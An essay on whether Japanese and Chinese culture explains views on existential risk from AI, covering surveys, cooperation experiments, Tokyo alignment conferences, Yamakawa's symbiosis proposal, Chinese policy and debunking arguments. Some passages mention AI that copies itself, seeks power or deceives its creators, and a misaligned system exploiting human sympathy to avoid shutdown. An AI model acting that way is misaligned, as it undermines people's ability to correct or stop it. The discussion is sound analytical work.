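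These beliefs had almost no relationship with attitudes to AI. In Japan, animistic people were very slightly more negative about using AI and very slightly more positive about emotional relationships with it. In Sweden there was no significant relationship. In both countries, people who worried that AI would take their work were more negative about it. The samples came largely from universities and personal contacts, and asking whether a house is alive may miss what matters in Shinto, which many people practise without holding firm beliefs. Even so, the result is evidence against animism having a large effect.

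*Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* provides much better evidence for a difference. Ikari, Sato and colleagues surveyed 1,979 people in Japan and 1,802 in the United States. They showed participants pictures of three humanoid robots and described 13 ways of mistreating one, such as firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods. Participants rated how acceptable each act was. The Japanese participants objected more, by about half a standard deviation. If scores in both countries follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would object more than a randomly chosen American about 65% of the time.

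Americans and Japanese had almost the same animism scores, so a difference in how animistic they are can't explain this gap. People in both countries were about equally likely to feel attached to objects or to feel that handmade things contain something of their maker. However, more animistic people in Japan cared more about robots, while in the United States they cared slightly less. Perhaps Japanese culture encourages people to extend to robots a feeling found in both countries. Ikari and colleagues left out questions about divinity in nature because these were too close to Shinto, so the two countries may still differ in specifically Shinto beliefs.

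The results give more support to another part of Joi Ito's argument, that Western religion places humans above everything else. Americans agreed more with statements about human superiority, and those who agreed most cared least about robots. Religious belief itself mattered very little, and was associated with slightly less care for robots in the United States and slightly more in Japan.

The Americans scored higher on a measure of concern for other people, so general kindness does not explain why the Japanese participants cared more about the robot. But caring about a robot is a judgement about how people should behave, so someone can think it wrong to shoot at a robot and also think a much more intelligent one would be dangerous.

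### Robots that look human

The robot's appearance also affects the comparison. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*, Castelo and Sarvary (2022) first showed 250 Americans and 143 Japanese a picture of one of three home robots. The Americans were more comfortable than the Japanese with the two that looked least human. The Japanese answered in English, which probably made them an unusual group, so Castelo and Sarvary translated their later surveys.

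In the next study, 200 Americans and 193 Japanese were split into four groups. One group saw a picture of Kuri, a small robot that looks little like a person. Another saw Nadine, a robot with realistic skin and hair that was made to resemble the scientist who designed it. The other two groups saw a photograph of that scientist, but one was told she was human and the other that she was a robot. The table gives their average comfort on a scale from 0 to 10.

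| Picture | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist, described as human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| Scientist, described as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |

Both groups put the pictures in the same order. Castelo and Sarvary write in their abstract that a more human appearance lowers comfort among Americans but not Japanese, yet in this study it also lowered comfort in Japan, by about half as much. A Japanese habit of choosing the middle of the scale doesn't explain the pattern well, because it should also have lowered the Japanese score for Kuri.

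Japanese participants rated the robots as more lifelike than Americans did, and people who found robots lifelike were more comfortable with them. Comfort still differed between the two countries after Castelo and Sarvary took this into account, so perceived lifelikeness explained at most part of the difference. In a third study, they described a robot called Pepper as either able or unable to understand and express emotions. Americans were less comfortable with Pepper when it was described as having this ability, but Japanese participants were not.

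This is some of the clearest evidence for a cultural difference, but it concerns how much a machine resembles a person, which may matter little for an AI without a body.

### Games with an AI partner

People may not behave as their answers suggest. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play games for small sums of money and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Earlier research gave them reasons to predict opposite results. They cite *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, a review of two decades of research by Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020), as evidence that people in Japan and South Korea encounter robots more often but like them less than Americans, Australians and the French do. Other work suggested that the Japanese were more willing to treat robots like people.

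In the Trust game, the first player can either stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. The second player knows the first has cooperated, so taking the 100 points can't be a defence against being cheated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time, so one may refuse to cooperate for fear that the other will refuse too. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how many cooperated.

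| Game and partner | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, with a human | 66% | 75% |
| Trust game, second player, with an AI | 56% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, with a human | 41% | 49% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, with an AI | 42% | 36% |

In the Trust game, Americans were far more willing to take advantage of an AI than of a person, and the difference between American and Japanese players was statistically significant. The pattern was similar in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the difference between the countries could have been due to chance. Japanese players who exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans. The Japanese players felt about as bad about exploiting an AI as about exploiting a person.

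Karpus and colleagues overstate their result when they say in their abstract that the exploitation of AI is absent in Japan. Japanese second players in the Trust game also cooperated less with the AI than with humans, by ten percentage points. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an exploitation effect of the size observed in Japan, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that there was no effect. The finding that Japanese participants exploited AI less than Americans did is better supported.

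The cause of this difference is unclear. Japanese players may have cared more about their reputation, or imagined that someone benefited from the AI's winnings, although nobody did. Karpus and colleagues use "culture" to mean only country of residence, and warn that language, politics or economic conditions could be responsible. They also mention research in which people in China found it more acceptable to mistreat self-driving cars than cars with human drivers. If Buddhism made people treat machines like humans, the effect should have appeared to some extent in China too.

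*Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that people in such experiments commonly cooperate less with AI than with humans, which researchers now call the "machine penalty". However, the paper concludes that in groups that mix people and AI agents, a partner's behaviour matters more than whether it is human. Karpus and colleagues' participants played only once, so their results can't show whether Americans would treat an AI better after it had cooperated with them many times.

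### Wanting control or connection

The argument about misaligned AI is largely about control, so how much control people want might matter more than how much affection they feel for machines. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, surveyed European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people about their ideal AI. They start from a distinction in cultural psychology between cultures where people tend to see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings, and cultures where people tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings, which also act on them.

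Compared with European Americans, the Chinese participants thought it less important to control AI and more important to connect with it, and they were happier for it to have autonomy, spontaneity and emotions. African Americans' answers resembled each group's in some ways. This result makes the study more informative than a comparison of two countries. Black and white Americans live under the same government and can watch the same films, so national policy and Hollywood alone can't explain all of the differences, though the groups also differ in income, history and reasons to trust institutions.

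The study of podcast guests found that optimists and pessimists about extinction shared most of their values. Ge and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary people in China and the United States may differ more from each other in their values about control. But Ge and colleagues asked about an ideal AI, which people presumably imagine as safe. Someone could want a wise machine to influence human life and still doubt that any company knows how to build one.

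Liking AI and fearing it can also vary separately. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 52 people in Germany and 60 in China to rate statements about what AI might do in the next decade. The Chinese participants were more optimistic, but their overall judgements depended about equally on the risks and benefits they saw, while the Germans' depended much more on the benefits. The samples were small and chosen for convenience. Brauner and colleagues also cite a 2022 comparison by Cornelia Sindermann and others, which found that Chinese participants accepted AI more than Germans did but found no confirmed difference in fear.

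### Whether stories change minds

All these studies compare people who already differ, so none can show that a story caused an attitude. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to showing this in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment on American views of "killer robots", meaning weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. People who had seen more films with frightening armed machines were more opposed to them. Reminding people of science fiction before asking about the weapons strengthened this pattern among heavy viewers.

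Young and Carpenter could randomly assign the reminder, but not the years of watching films, so people who already distrusted military technology may have preferred those films. Opposing a weapon is also a political position that someone can hold without believing that machines will rebel.

The answers from Sweden and Japan give little support to the idea that films make people afraid of AI. Participants who thought popular culture portrayed AI negatively were not clearly more negative about it. Swedes who had seen more Western films and series about AI were less negative about emotional relationships with it, perhaps because people who like technology watch more of them. Japanese participants had seen an average of 0.9 of the 13 Western titles on the list, compared with 3.2 for the Swedes.

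News has a clearer effect. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned a total of 10,800 participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks but didn't reduce concern about present harms such as bias, which worried participants much more throughout. Field's much smaller experiment with short passages had found no clear effect.

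Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from current problems, and their results count against it. If reading a few headlines about extinction can raise concern, people may also be more worried in countries whose newspapers carry more of them, whatever the local religion or folklore. But headlines present their claims as fact or expert opinion, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of seeing *The Terminator* as a child. It also can't show how long the concern lasts.

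### From warmth to belief about extinction

Warmth towards machines might make people calm about extinction if it led them to expect a powerful machine to treat them well, as Naho Kitano's account of Japanese ethics suggests. Karpus and colleagues' experiment offers a small test of this, because players also predicted what their partner would do. In the second player's role, 70% of the Japanese expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 83% of the Americans. Across both games the gap was smaller and could have been chance, but the results are no evidence that the Japanese expected better behaviour from machines. They treated the AI more kindly than the Americans did without trusting it more. However, what people expect of an AI in a game for a few hundred yen may differ from what they expect of a superintelligence deciding what to do with humanity.

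Attitudes to control could affect answers about existential risk in a different way. AI Impacts' surveys include questions about "severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, and a person who is comfortable with machines that influence human life may count fewer futures as disempowerment. That could lower their estimate even if they expected the same events as a more worried person. It should make no difference to a question about extinction alone, because wanting a closer connection with AI wouldn't change what someone counts as extinction.

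Warmth towards machines could make AI more dangerous. People who feel guilty about exploiting a machine, or think it wrong to harm one, may hesitate to switch it off when it misbehaves, and a misaligned system could appeal to their sympathy. Countries where people are fond of machines would then have more reason to worry about AI, whether or not people there noticed. None of these experiments asked anyone to shut down an AI that was trying to keep running.

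## What happened when the argument was taken to Japan and China

None of those experiments gave people the full argument for existential risk and then followed them for months or years. However, campaigners have taken the argument to Japan, and some published frank accounts of how it went. These accounts have no control group and may describe untypical cases, but they can still count for or against an explanation. If Japanese researchers were calm because they had never heard the argument, hearing it should have worried them, whereas if they were calm because of deeper beliefs about minds and machines, they should have understood it and stayed calm.

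### The Tokyo conference of 2023

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and Araya, a Japanese company that works on AI and neuroscience, organised the first Japan AI Alignment Conference in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement, paid for it. According to Conjecture's announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, the main aim was to explain the problem of controlling AI to Japanese researchers, though the organisers also wanted Western researchers to hear Japanese ideas about safety.

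Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* (2023) reports 65 participants: 27 from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. Everyone spoke English, but some not comfortably, and the introductory talk was too fast and too technical for newcomers. Participants discussed the word "alignment" at length. They said it translates poorly into Japanese, which made it harder to grasp what a "misaligned" system would be and might hold back a Japanese community with that name. Japanese writers generally spell out the English word phonetically, which gives a newcomer no clue to its meaning. Japan could look indifferent to the argument if few people there have heard it in words they understand.

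The remark that best fits a cultural explanation came from a senior researcher at RIKEN, one of Japan's top research institutes, who said that "it is obviously impossible to control a superintelligence, but living alongside one seems possible." Conjecture attributes this outlook to Buddhist and Shinto ideas, which it believes lead people in Japan to conclude that a superintelligence will be conscious and aligned by default. But the researcher said only that coexistence seems possible. Many people in Berkeley would agree that a superintelligence can't be controlled, and would find that terrifying. The disagreement is about what machines will do once people lose control of them, and culture could plausibly influence beliefs about that. However, this was one researcher, and Conjecture doesn't report how many others agreed.

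In Conjecture's survey after the event, 91% of respondents said they would recommend the conference to a friend, and nearly all those from Japan said they now knew more about alignment. Asked how the conference had affected their thinking, most respondents expressed urgency and concern, and wanted to direct their research towards the problem. This supports the idea that Japanese researchers had been calm because they had not been exposed to the argument. It is also hard to reconcile with Conjecture's own account of Japanese beliefs, because two days of talks should not have alarmed people who were sure that a superintelligence would be friendly.

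The survey has several weaknesses. Araya chose whom to invite from Japan, and those who accepted were willing to spend a weekend on the subject. They were also giving their opinion of their hosts' main cause directly to those hosts. Conjecture doesn't report how many people answered or how worried they were beforehand. OpenAI released GPT-4 two days after the conference, so some respondents may have been reacting to that news. A better test would invite Japanese researchers at random and present the case in Japanese. Before the event and again some months later, the organisers would ask them whether people could control a superintelligence and whether people could survive without controlling it.

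Conjecture had an interest in calling the event a success, and did so, but it also listed many failures. Western participants found the event less helpful, and one said it had not helped at all. A RIKEN event that weekend kept away some researchers who had wanted to come. Conjecture thought the evidence was compatible with two futures: a few students and companies would chat about alignment and little more would come of it, or the group would grow and contribute ideas to the field.

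### What followed in Japan

Ryota Kanai, who runs Araya, helped found the AI Alignment Network, a nonprofit that brings together Japanese researchers. Its chair, Koichi Takahashi, reported in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024) that the network had about 100 active members in its online workspace by June 2024 and planned to offer the first introductory course on alignment in Japanese. Takahashi wrote that long-term risks still received relatively little attention in Japan and that the country had only a minor presence in alignment research. The network hoped to make alignment a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within 18 months.

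Some of the network's leaders had been thinking about these questions long before the conference. Takahashi published a paper on scenarios for future machine intelligence in 2018, and Hiroshi Yamakawa, another director, discussed AGI in a 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute. Yet no movement formed around them, just as none had formed around Good in Oxford. Exposure alone doesn't seem to be enough to start a movement, although these specialists may simply have lacked a patron like James Martin.

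The next conference, a two-day meeting on technical safety in April 2024, drew mostly foreigners. A local group called AI Safety 東京 (Tokyo) held it with the company Noeon Research, and 105 people attended in person. AI Safety 東京's *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo* (2024) reports that only 20% of attendees were native Japanese speakers. Most attendees lived in Japan, where migrants make up only about 2% of the population.

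The organisers suggest two explanations. Talks in English may have put off Japanese speakers, or AI safety may be so much less popular among Japanese people that even a small migrant population contains more people who care about it. AI Safety 東京 runs its monthly study group in English, while the AI Alignment Network runs one in Japanese, so comparing who attends each would be an easy way to start testing these explanations.

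The conference later moved from Japan to England. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025* (2025) advertises a single afternoon in Tokyo with 120 seats. *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* (2026) advertises a full day in Oxford with room for 300 people, and the speakers include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once Bostrom's administrator. The reasons for the move may have been practical, as one person who attended in 2024 had named jet lag as the main obstacle to coming back. But the move is also what the network explanation would predict, since an event that began partly to introduce Japanese researchers to the field ended up in one of the places where the field was already strong.

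Japanese academic publishing also seems to show little interest in AI safety. In 2026 Fumito Takahashi, in *AI Safety Discussions*, analysed the titles of 1,302 papers from the Journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence published between 2001 and 2025. Only 14, or about 1%, contained a term related to AI safety. However, most of those years came before safety research took off anywhere, and without a count from a comparable Western journal it is hard to tell whether 1% is unusually low.

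A search of titles can also miss relevant work. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024), published by the same society, warns that superintelligence may pose catastrophic risks. It appeared in a series of technical reports rather than in the journal, and its title contains none of the usual safety terms, so Fumito Takahashi's method would have missed it for either reason.

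The Japanese government founded an AI Safety Institute in 2024. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes safety as reducing physical, psychological and economic risks to society while protecting fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The institute writes guides for businesses, works with companies on robots and health care, and helps to draft international standards, but its account of its work doesn't include loss of control over AI. In March 2026 it had about 30 staff, compared with about 200 at the British institute, though a cabinet plan calls for roughly doubling the Japanese staff. The institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, so its staff have had contact with people who take extinction seriously, but this doesn't seem to have changed its priorities much.

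In a talk called "New Horizons for AI Alignment" (*AIアライメントの新たな地平*, 2025), Yusuke Hayashi, another director of the AI Alignment Network, gave a reason unrelated to Shinto, arguing that only companies and governments trying to build AGI consider alignment seriously. In Hayashi's view, they are all in San Francisco or between Beijing and Shanghai, and Japan lacks the capacity to build AGI. This fits the Japanese institute, which mostly helps people who use AI. It doesn't fit Oxford in 2005, where Bostrom founded his institute although nobody nearby was trying to build AGI. But it predicts that people in China, where companies build frontier models, should be more interested in the problem than people in Japan.

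### The symbiosis view

The most developed Japanese response to the argument accepts most of it. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024), Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, says that superintelligence will probably arrive and that stopping its development would be difficult. Citing Bostrom on instrumental convergence, he expects such a system to put its own survival ahead of people, possibly with devastating results. He also doubts that anyone will find a way to control it, though he doesn't rule this out.

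Yamakawa and Western alignment researchers disagree about what to do next. The Western researchers mostly hope to give a system the right goals before it becomes too powerful, and some of the most worried want companies to stop building until someone knows how to do that. Yamakawa wants people to prepare for the case in which both efforts fail. His proposed research would study how a society of superintelligent machines might develop ethics, how people could influence it and how they would need to adapt.

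He does not seem to assume that machines will be friendly. He describes the field as an attempt to build "humanity's last bastion of survival" and asks at what stage machines would stop needing humans. He suggests considering a switch that would set off a worldwide electromagnetic pulse, or deceiving a superintelligence about how many kill switches people have, though he warns that such measures could destroy trust.

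An obvious objection is that living alongside a superintelligence also requires solving the alignment problem, because a system that neither cares about people nor needs them has no reason to keep them alive. Inoue (2026), in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, offers a possible answer based on a scenario Yamakawa outlined in his 2017 interview, in which many AI systems, people and companies depend on one another like species in an ecosystem. Inoue argues that instrumental convergence then protects people, because keeping the network stable helps each system achieve its goals, whatever they are. People have less protection in Bostrom's two scenarios, where one system dominates or several compete.

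Inoue also lists ways the ecosystem could fail, such as a faulty system spreading its errors to the rest. But the weakest point in the argument is probably the assumption that machines would continue to need people. Horses and humans depended on each other for thousands of years, until engines replaced horses. Machines could keep a stable network of their own and still decide they had no use for the humans in it.

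In June 2025 Yamakawa published a manifesto for people to sign, which declares that humanity's best hope is to let humans and AIs "live in symbiosis and flourish together". *Greetings on the Establishment of “Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter”* (Yamakawa, 2026) announced that the AI Alignment Network had made this work a formal part of the organisation. *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, also by Yamakawa, describes a series of discussions meant to overcome the doubts of people who were reluctant to sign. Yamakawa would presumably have had less persuading to do if Japanese culture made the idea seem obvious.

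Yamakawa and Matsuo's earlier paper, *Life revolution scenario*, went further and suggested giving control of technology to a society of digital life forms so that life could continue for ever. They later withdrew it from the journal they had submitted it to, and when Yamakawa reworked the first half for a conference, he emphasised how the research could help humanity survive. The idea isn't peculiar to Japan, since some influential people in the Bay Area are also relaxed about humans giving way to machines.

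Yamakawa concedes that, because he is Japanese, Japanese culture has undoubtedly influenced the symbiosis concept. Culture may well affect which response to the danger seems natural, but that is a much smaller claim than saying it prevents people from seeing the danger. It could also affect survey answers, since someone with views like Yamakawa's might think people are likely to lose control of AI but much less likely to die out.

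### Chinese scientists and officials

The Chinese public is among the most enthusiastic about AI in the world. If this enthusiasm came from a tradition that made the argument for existential risk hard to believe, we would expect Chinese scientists and officials to have shown little interest in the argument.

Several prominent Chinese scientists have nevertheless signed warnings. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and the West to discuss extreme risks, with meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in 2025. Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He signed the first three statements, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and took part in the Shanghai meeting, which was about misalignment. In Beijing the scientists recommended "red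 lines" that developers should not cross, and they repeated these in the Venice statement, published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The red lines include developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power or deceive its creators.

These meetings aren't evidence that Chinese scientists reached the belief independently, because the first took place in Oxford and the organisers probably invited scientists who were already concerned. But Yao's signature counts against the idea that the argument makes sense only to people who grew up with Western stories or religion. Yao had already won a Turing Award, so it is also hard to see what he would gain professionally by signing.

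In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models over the previous six months. This count isn't directly comparable with the 14 Japanese titles in 25 years, because Fumito Takahashi searched the titles in a single journal, while Concordia AI counted relevant papers from across a much larger country. More papers also don't necessarily mean better protection. In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse of frontier models were improving, while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

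Chinese officials had by then been writing about loss of control for almost two years. In September 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, published an AI safety framework under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the framework said nobody could rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also describes growing concern in China about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote in a commentary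 on the regulator's website that the framework aimed to protect, among other things, humanity's long-term survival.

TC260 went further in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee wrote that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and urged people to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed what they can foresee and control. This is close to the argument Good made in the 1960s. However, the framework's first priority is promoting AI innovation.

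President Xi Jinping (2026) also raised the concern when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. His speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, called for measures to "forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI in particular. She doubts, though, that China's leaders are worried about alignment in the sense that safety researchers mean. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

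Many Chinese officials seem to regard the danger as real but manageable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near future. At Davos in 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to driving on a highway, where people can't accelerate confidently unless the brakes work (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*). On this view, safety makes faster development possible, whereas people in Berkeley more often give the same danger as a reason to slow down.

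Chinese officials are also suspicious of American warnings. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that, after the alarm of September 2026, a China Daily editorial called proposals by American AI leaders to slow development a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering". The next day Guo urged countries to strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The Chinese government evidently accepts part of the argument but distrusts the people who make it most loudly. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

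Another specialist in the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, writes that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the most general models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and paid more attention as those models approached the frontier. This is what Hayashi's explanation would predict, and it also supports the idea that being near the technology produces worry. But TC260 described the loss-of-control scenario in 2024, when Chinese models were further behind, so nearness can't be the whole explanation. Lu also suggests a diplomatic motive, since a government that wants to lead on AI has to show that it shares other countries' concerns.

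Official approval makes later Chinese statements harder to interpret. A Chinese researcher who mentioned loss of control after July 2026 may have been repeating the leader's language, and one who stayed silent before then may have feared sounding eccentric. Yao's signature in 2023 is therefore better evidence of private belief than a similar statement would be now.

### What remains of an "East Asian" explanation

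China, Japan and South Korea all have Buddhist and Confucian traditions, and people in all three are less nervous about AI products than Americans are. But China's president has warned about losing control of AI, while Japan's safety institute concentrates on other risks. Traditions that China and Japan share can't explain this difference. South Korea has also had some contact with the argument. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting there on the risks of AGI, whose programme committee included a Korean and a Chinese computer scientist. Earlier workshops in the series took place in Singapore and several Western cities, but not in Tokyo.

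This comparison is consistent with an explanation based on Shinto, because Shinto is particular to Japan. But Japan and China also differ in ways unrelated to religion. China has companies building frontier models and a ruling party that wants control over most things, including technology. Japan has fewer people working at the frontier, and its safety institute struggles to hire experts because it offers civil service salaries. Any of these differences could make Chinese officials more interested than Japanese officials in the risk of losing control of AI, whatever people in the two countries believe about spirits in machines.

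Xi and Yamakawa also want nearly opposite things. Xi wants AI to be a trusted tool that is "always under human control", which is close to what most Western alignment researchers are trying to achieve. Yamakawa wants people to stop thinking of themselves as masters and AI as a servant, because he doubts that the arrangement can last. Xi asked in the same speech how humans should get along with "thinking machines", so the two may have some common ground. But his determination to keep AI under control counts against the claim that East Asians naturally expect harmony with machines.

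## Does a local cause count against a belief?

If founders, friendships and grants explain much of why worried people gathered in Berkeley, Oxford and London, a sceptic may conclude that nobody elsewhere needs to take the worry seriously. This is a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. It goes like this:

1. People in Berkeley, Oxford and London believe in existential risk from AI because of where they are.
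2. Where they are has no bearing on whether the belief is true.
3. If people hold a belief because of something that has no bearing on its truth, the belief is unjustified.
4. So their belief is unjustified.

Someone who believed in existential risk from AI before moving to Berkeley can't have got the belief from living there. A sceptic could say instead that people believe it because of what they happened to read and whom they happened to meet. That explanation covers far more believers, but what they read included arguments, and a good argument is relevant to whether the belief is true.

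Even a perfect debunking argument wouldn't show that AI is safe. Rejecting a claim as false because of how people came to believe it is called the genetic fallacy. A man who expects rain because a fortune-teller predicted it has no good reason for his belief, but it may still rain. In the commentary *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot notes that the philosopher G. A. Cohen questioned whether beliefs of this kind were rational, not whether they were true.

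### Cohen's choice of Oxford

Cohen's example was one of his own beliefs. In 1961 he could go to either Oxford or Harvard for graduate school, and he chose Oxford because moving from Montreal to Europe sounded more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to divide truths into analytic ones, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", which are true because of what the words mean, and synthetic ones, which depend on what the world is like. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, denied that anyone could draw this distinction. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad. But most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard sided with Quine, and in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Cohen (2000) wrote that he could not believe this was an accident.

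Cohen thought he had reasons for his belief, but it disturbed him that people at Harvard had reasons that seemed just as good, so only his choice of university explained why he disagreed with them. He compares this to identical twins separated at birth, one of whom grows up a devout Catholic and the other a devout Presbyterian. When they meet, each realises that she would probably have held her sister's beliefs if they had swapped homes. Cohen proposes that people have good reason to believe a claim over its rival only if they can justifiably think their grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival.

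This principle is narrower than the sceptic's third premise. Someone who learned as a child that the earth is round would have believed it was flat if their parents had taught them so. Cohen says this need not trouble them, because their grounds for thinking it is round are overwhelming. A local cause is therefore a problem only for people who can't point to better evidence than their opponents have.

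Someone in Berkeley might reply that people there know the case for existential risk in more depth than their critics do. Field's survey gives this reply some support, since most of the machine learning researchers surveyed barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". Cohen considered the same defence of his own belief in the analytic/synthetic distinction and rejected it. Oxford may have taught him a deeper case for the distinction, but he could be fairly sure that Harvard taught an equally deep case against it.

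Whether Cohen's objection works against people in Berkeley depends on whom they disagree with. Some critics know the arguments well and have detailed replies, so believers can't dismiss them as uninformed. But many people who are calm about AI have never studied the question, and there is no reason to assume they have an equally thorough case. *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008), a blog post about Cohen's example, makes a similar distinction, arguing that Cohen should give up his belief if the opposing reasons, considered impartially, are at least as weighty as his own.

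### When an irrelevant influence should matter

Some causes of a belief are also grounds for it. In *You just believe that because*, Roger White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. White is sceptical that other causes do much by themselves to undermine a belief. He argues that Cohen's story worries us only because it reminds us that intelligent people disagree with him. If so, telling a researcher that she believes in AI risk only because she lives in Berkeley gives her no reason for doubt beyond the fact that informed people elsewhere disagree, which she already knew.

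Katia Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, disagrees. She defines an irrelevant influence as something that has affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether it is true. Suppose you read some data on pet therapy in an experiment and conclude that it helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to make half the participants misread the data, but won't say which half. There is now a 50% chance that you misread it. You should become less confident even if nobody disagrees with you, and you can't escape this by arguing that pet therapy works, so you must have been in the half that read the data correctly.

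Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or their arguments for it. White had considered a stricter rule, under which people must revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable. He warned that this rule leads to doubting almost everything, since nobody can independently prove that their whole way of thinking works. Vavova's rule avoids this problem because it doesn't require people to revise a belief merely because they could be mistaken.

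On her account, Cohen should probably have worried, because he thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well, and one of them must have been leading its students to a false view. He would have had less reason to worry if Quine had been so charismatic, and Oxford's A. J. Ayer so dull, that Harvard students were more likely than Oxford students to be swayed by a professor's charisma.

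To apply the rule, a safety researcher in Berkeley would have to set aside the argument from misalignment and ask how reliable her community is. She would find some reasons for doubt, such as shared reading lists, jobs that depend on the belief and insiders' complaints about insularity. In the community's favour, Shane Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028 when leading researchers dismissed the idea, and his forecast now looks much better than theirs. But a good forecast of when powerful AI will arrive doesn't guarantee good judgement about whether it will kill people.

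The researcher should therefore lose some confidence, though Vavova's rule doesn't specify how much. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning what influenced a belief makes people worry about it but doesn't justify giving it up. Yarandi argues that the worry still gives them a practical reason to act. The researcher could, for example, ask a well-informed critic to look for the weakest step in her argument.

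### What a group's belief is worth as evidence

People outside these communities face a different question, which is how much the belief of people in Berkeley should change their own minds. A group's belief is evidence for a claim only if the group would be less likely to hold it if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence by dividing the probability that the group would believe the claim if it were true by the probability that it would believe the claim if it were false. Outsiders can multiply their earlier odds by this ratio to get their new odds.

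Suppose an outsider gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that AI built by today's methods would cause an existential catastrophe (all figures here are invented). Suppose also that a community like Berkeley's would have a 90% chance of coming to believe the claim if it were true, and still a 60% chance if it were false, because the founders, donors and books would be the same. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, so learning that the community believes the claim moves the outsider's odds to 1.5 to 9, or about 14%.

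Suppose that a group with no ties to that community would have a 60% chance of believing the claim if it were true and a 10% chance if it were false. The ratio is 6, so the group's belief raises the outsider's estimate from 10% to 40%. This group is more likely to miss a real danger, but its belief is stronger evidence because it would rarely believe the claim if it were false.

If a community would be equally likely to believe the claim whether it was true or false, the ratio is 1 and the outsider's estimate stays at 10%. A debunking argument can achieve no more than this, because the estimate would fall below 10% only if people in Berkeley were more likely to believe in the danger when it wasn't real, and it is hard to see why they would be.

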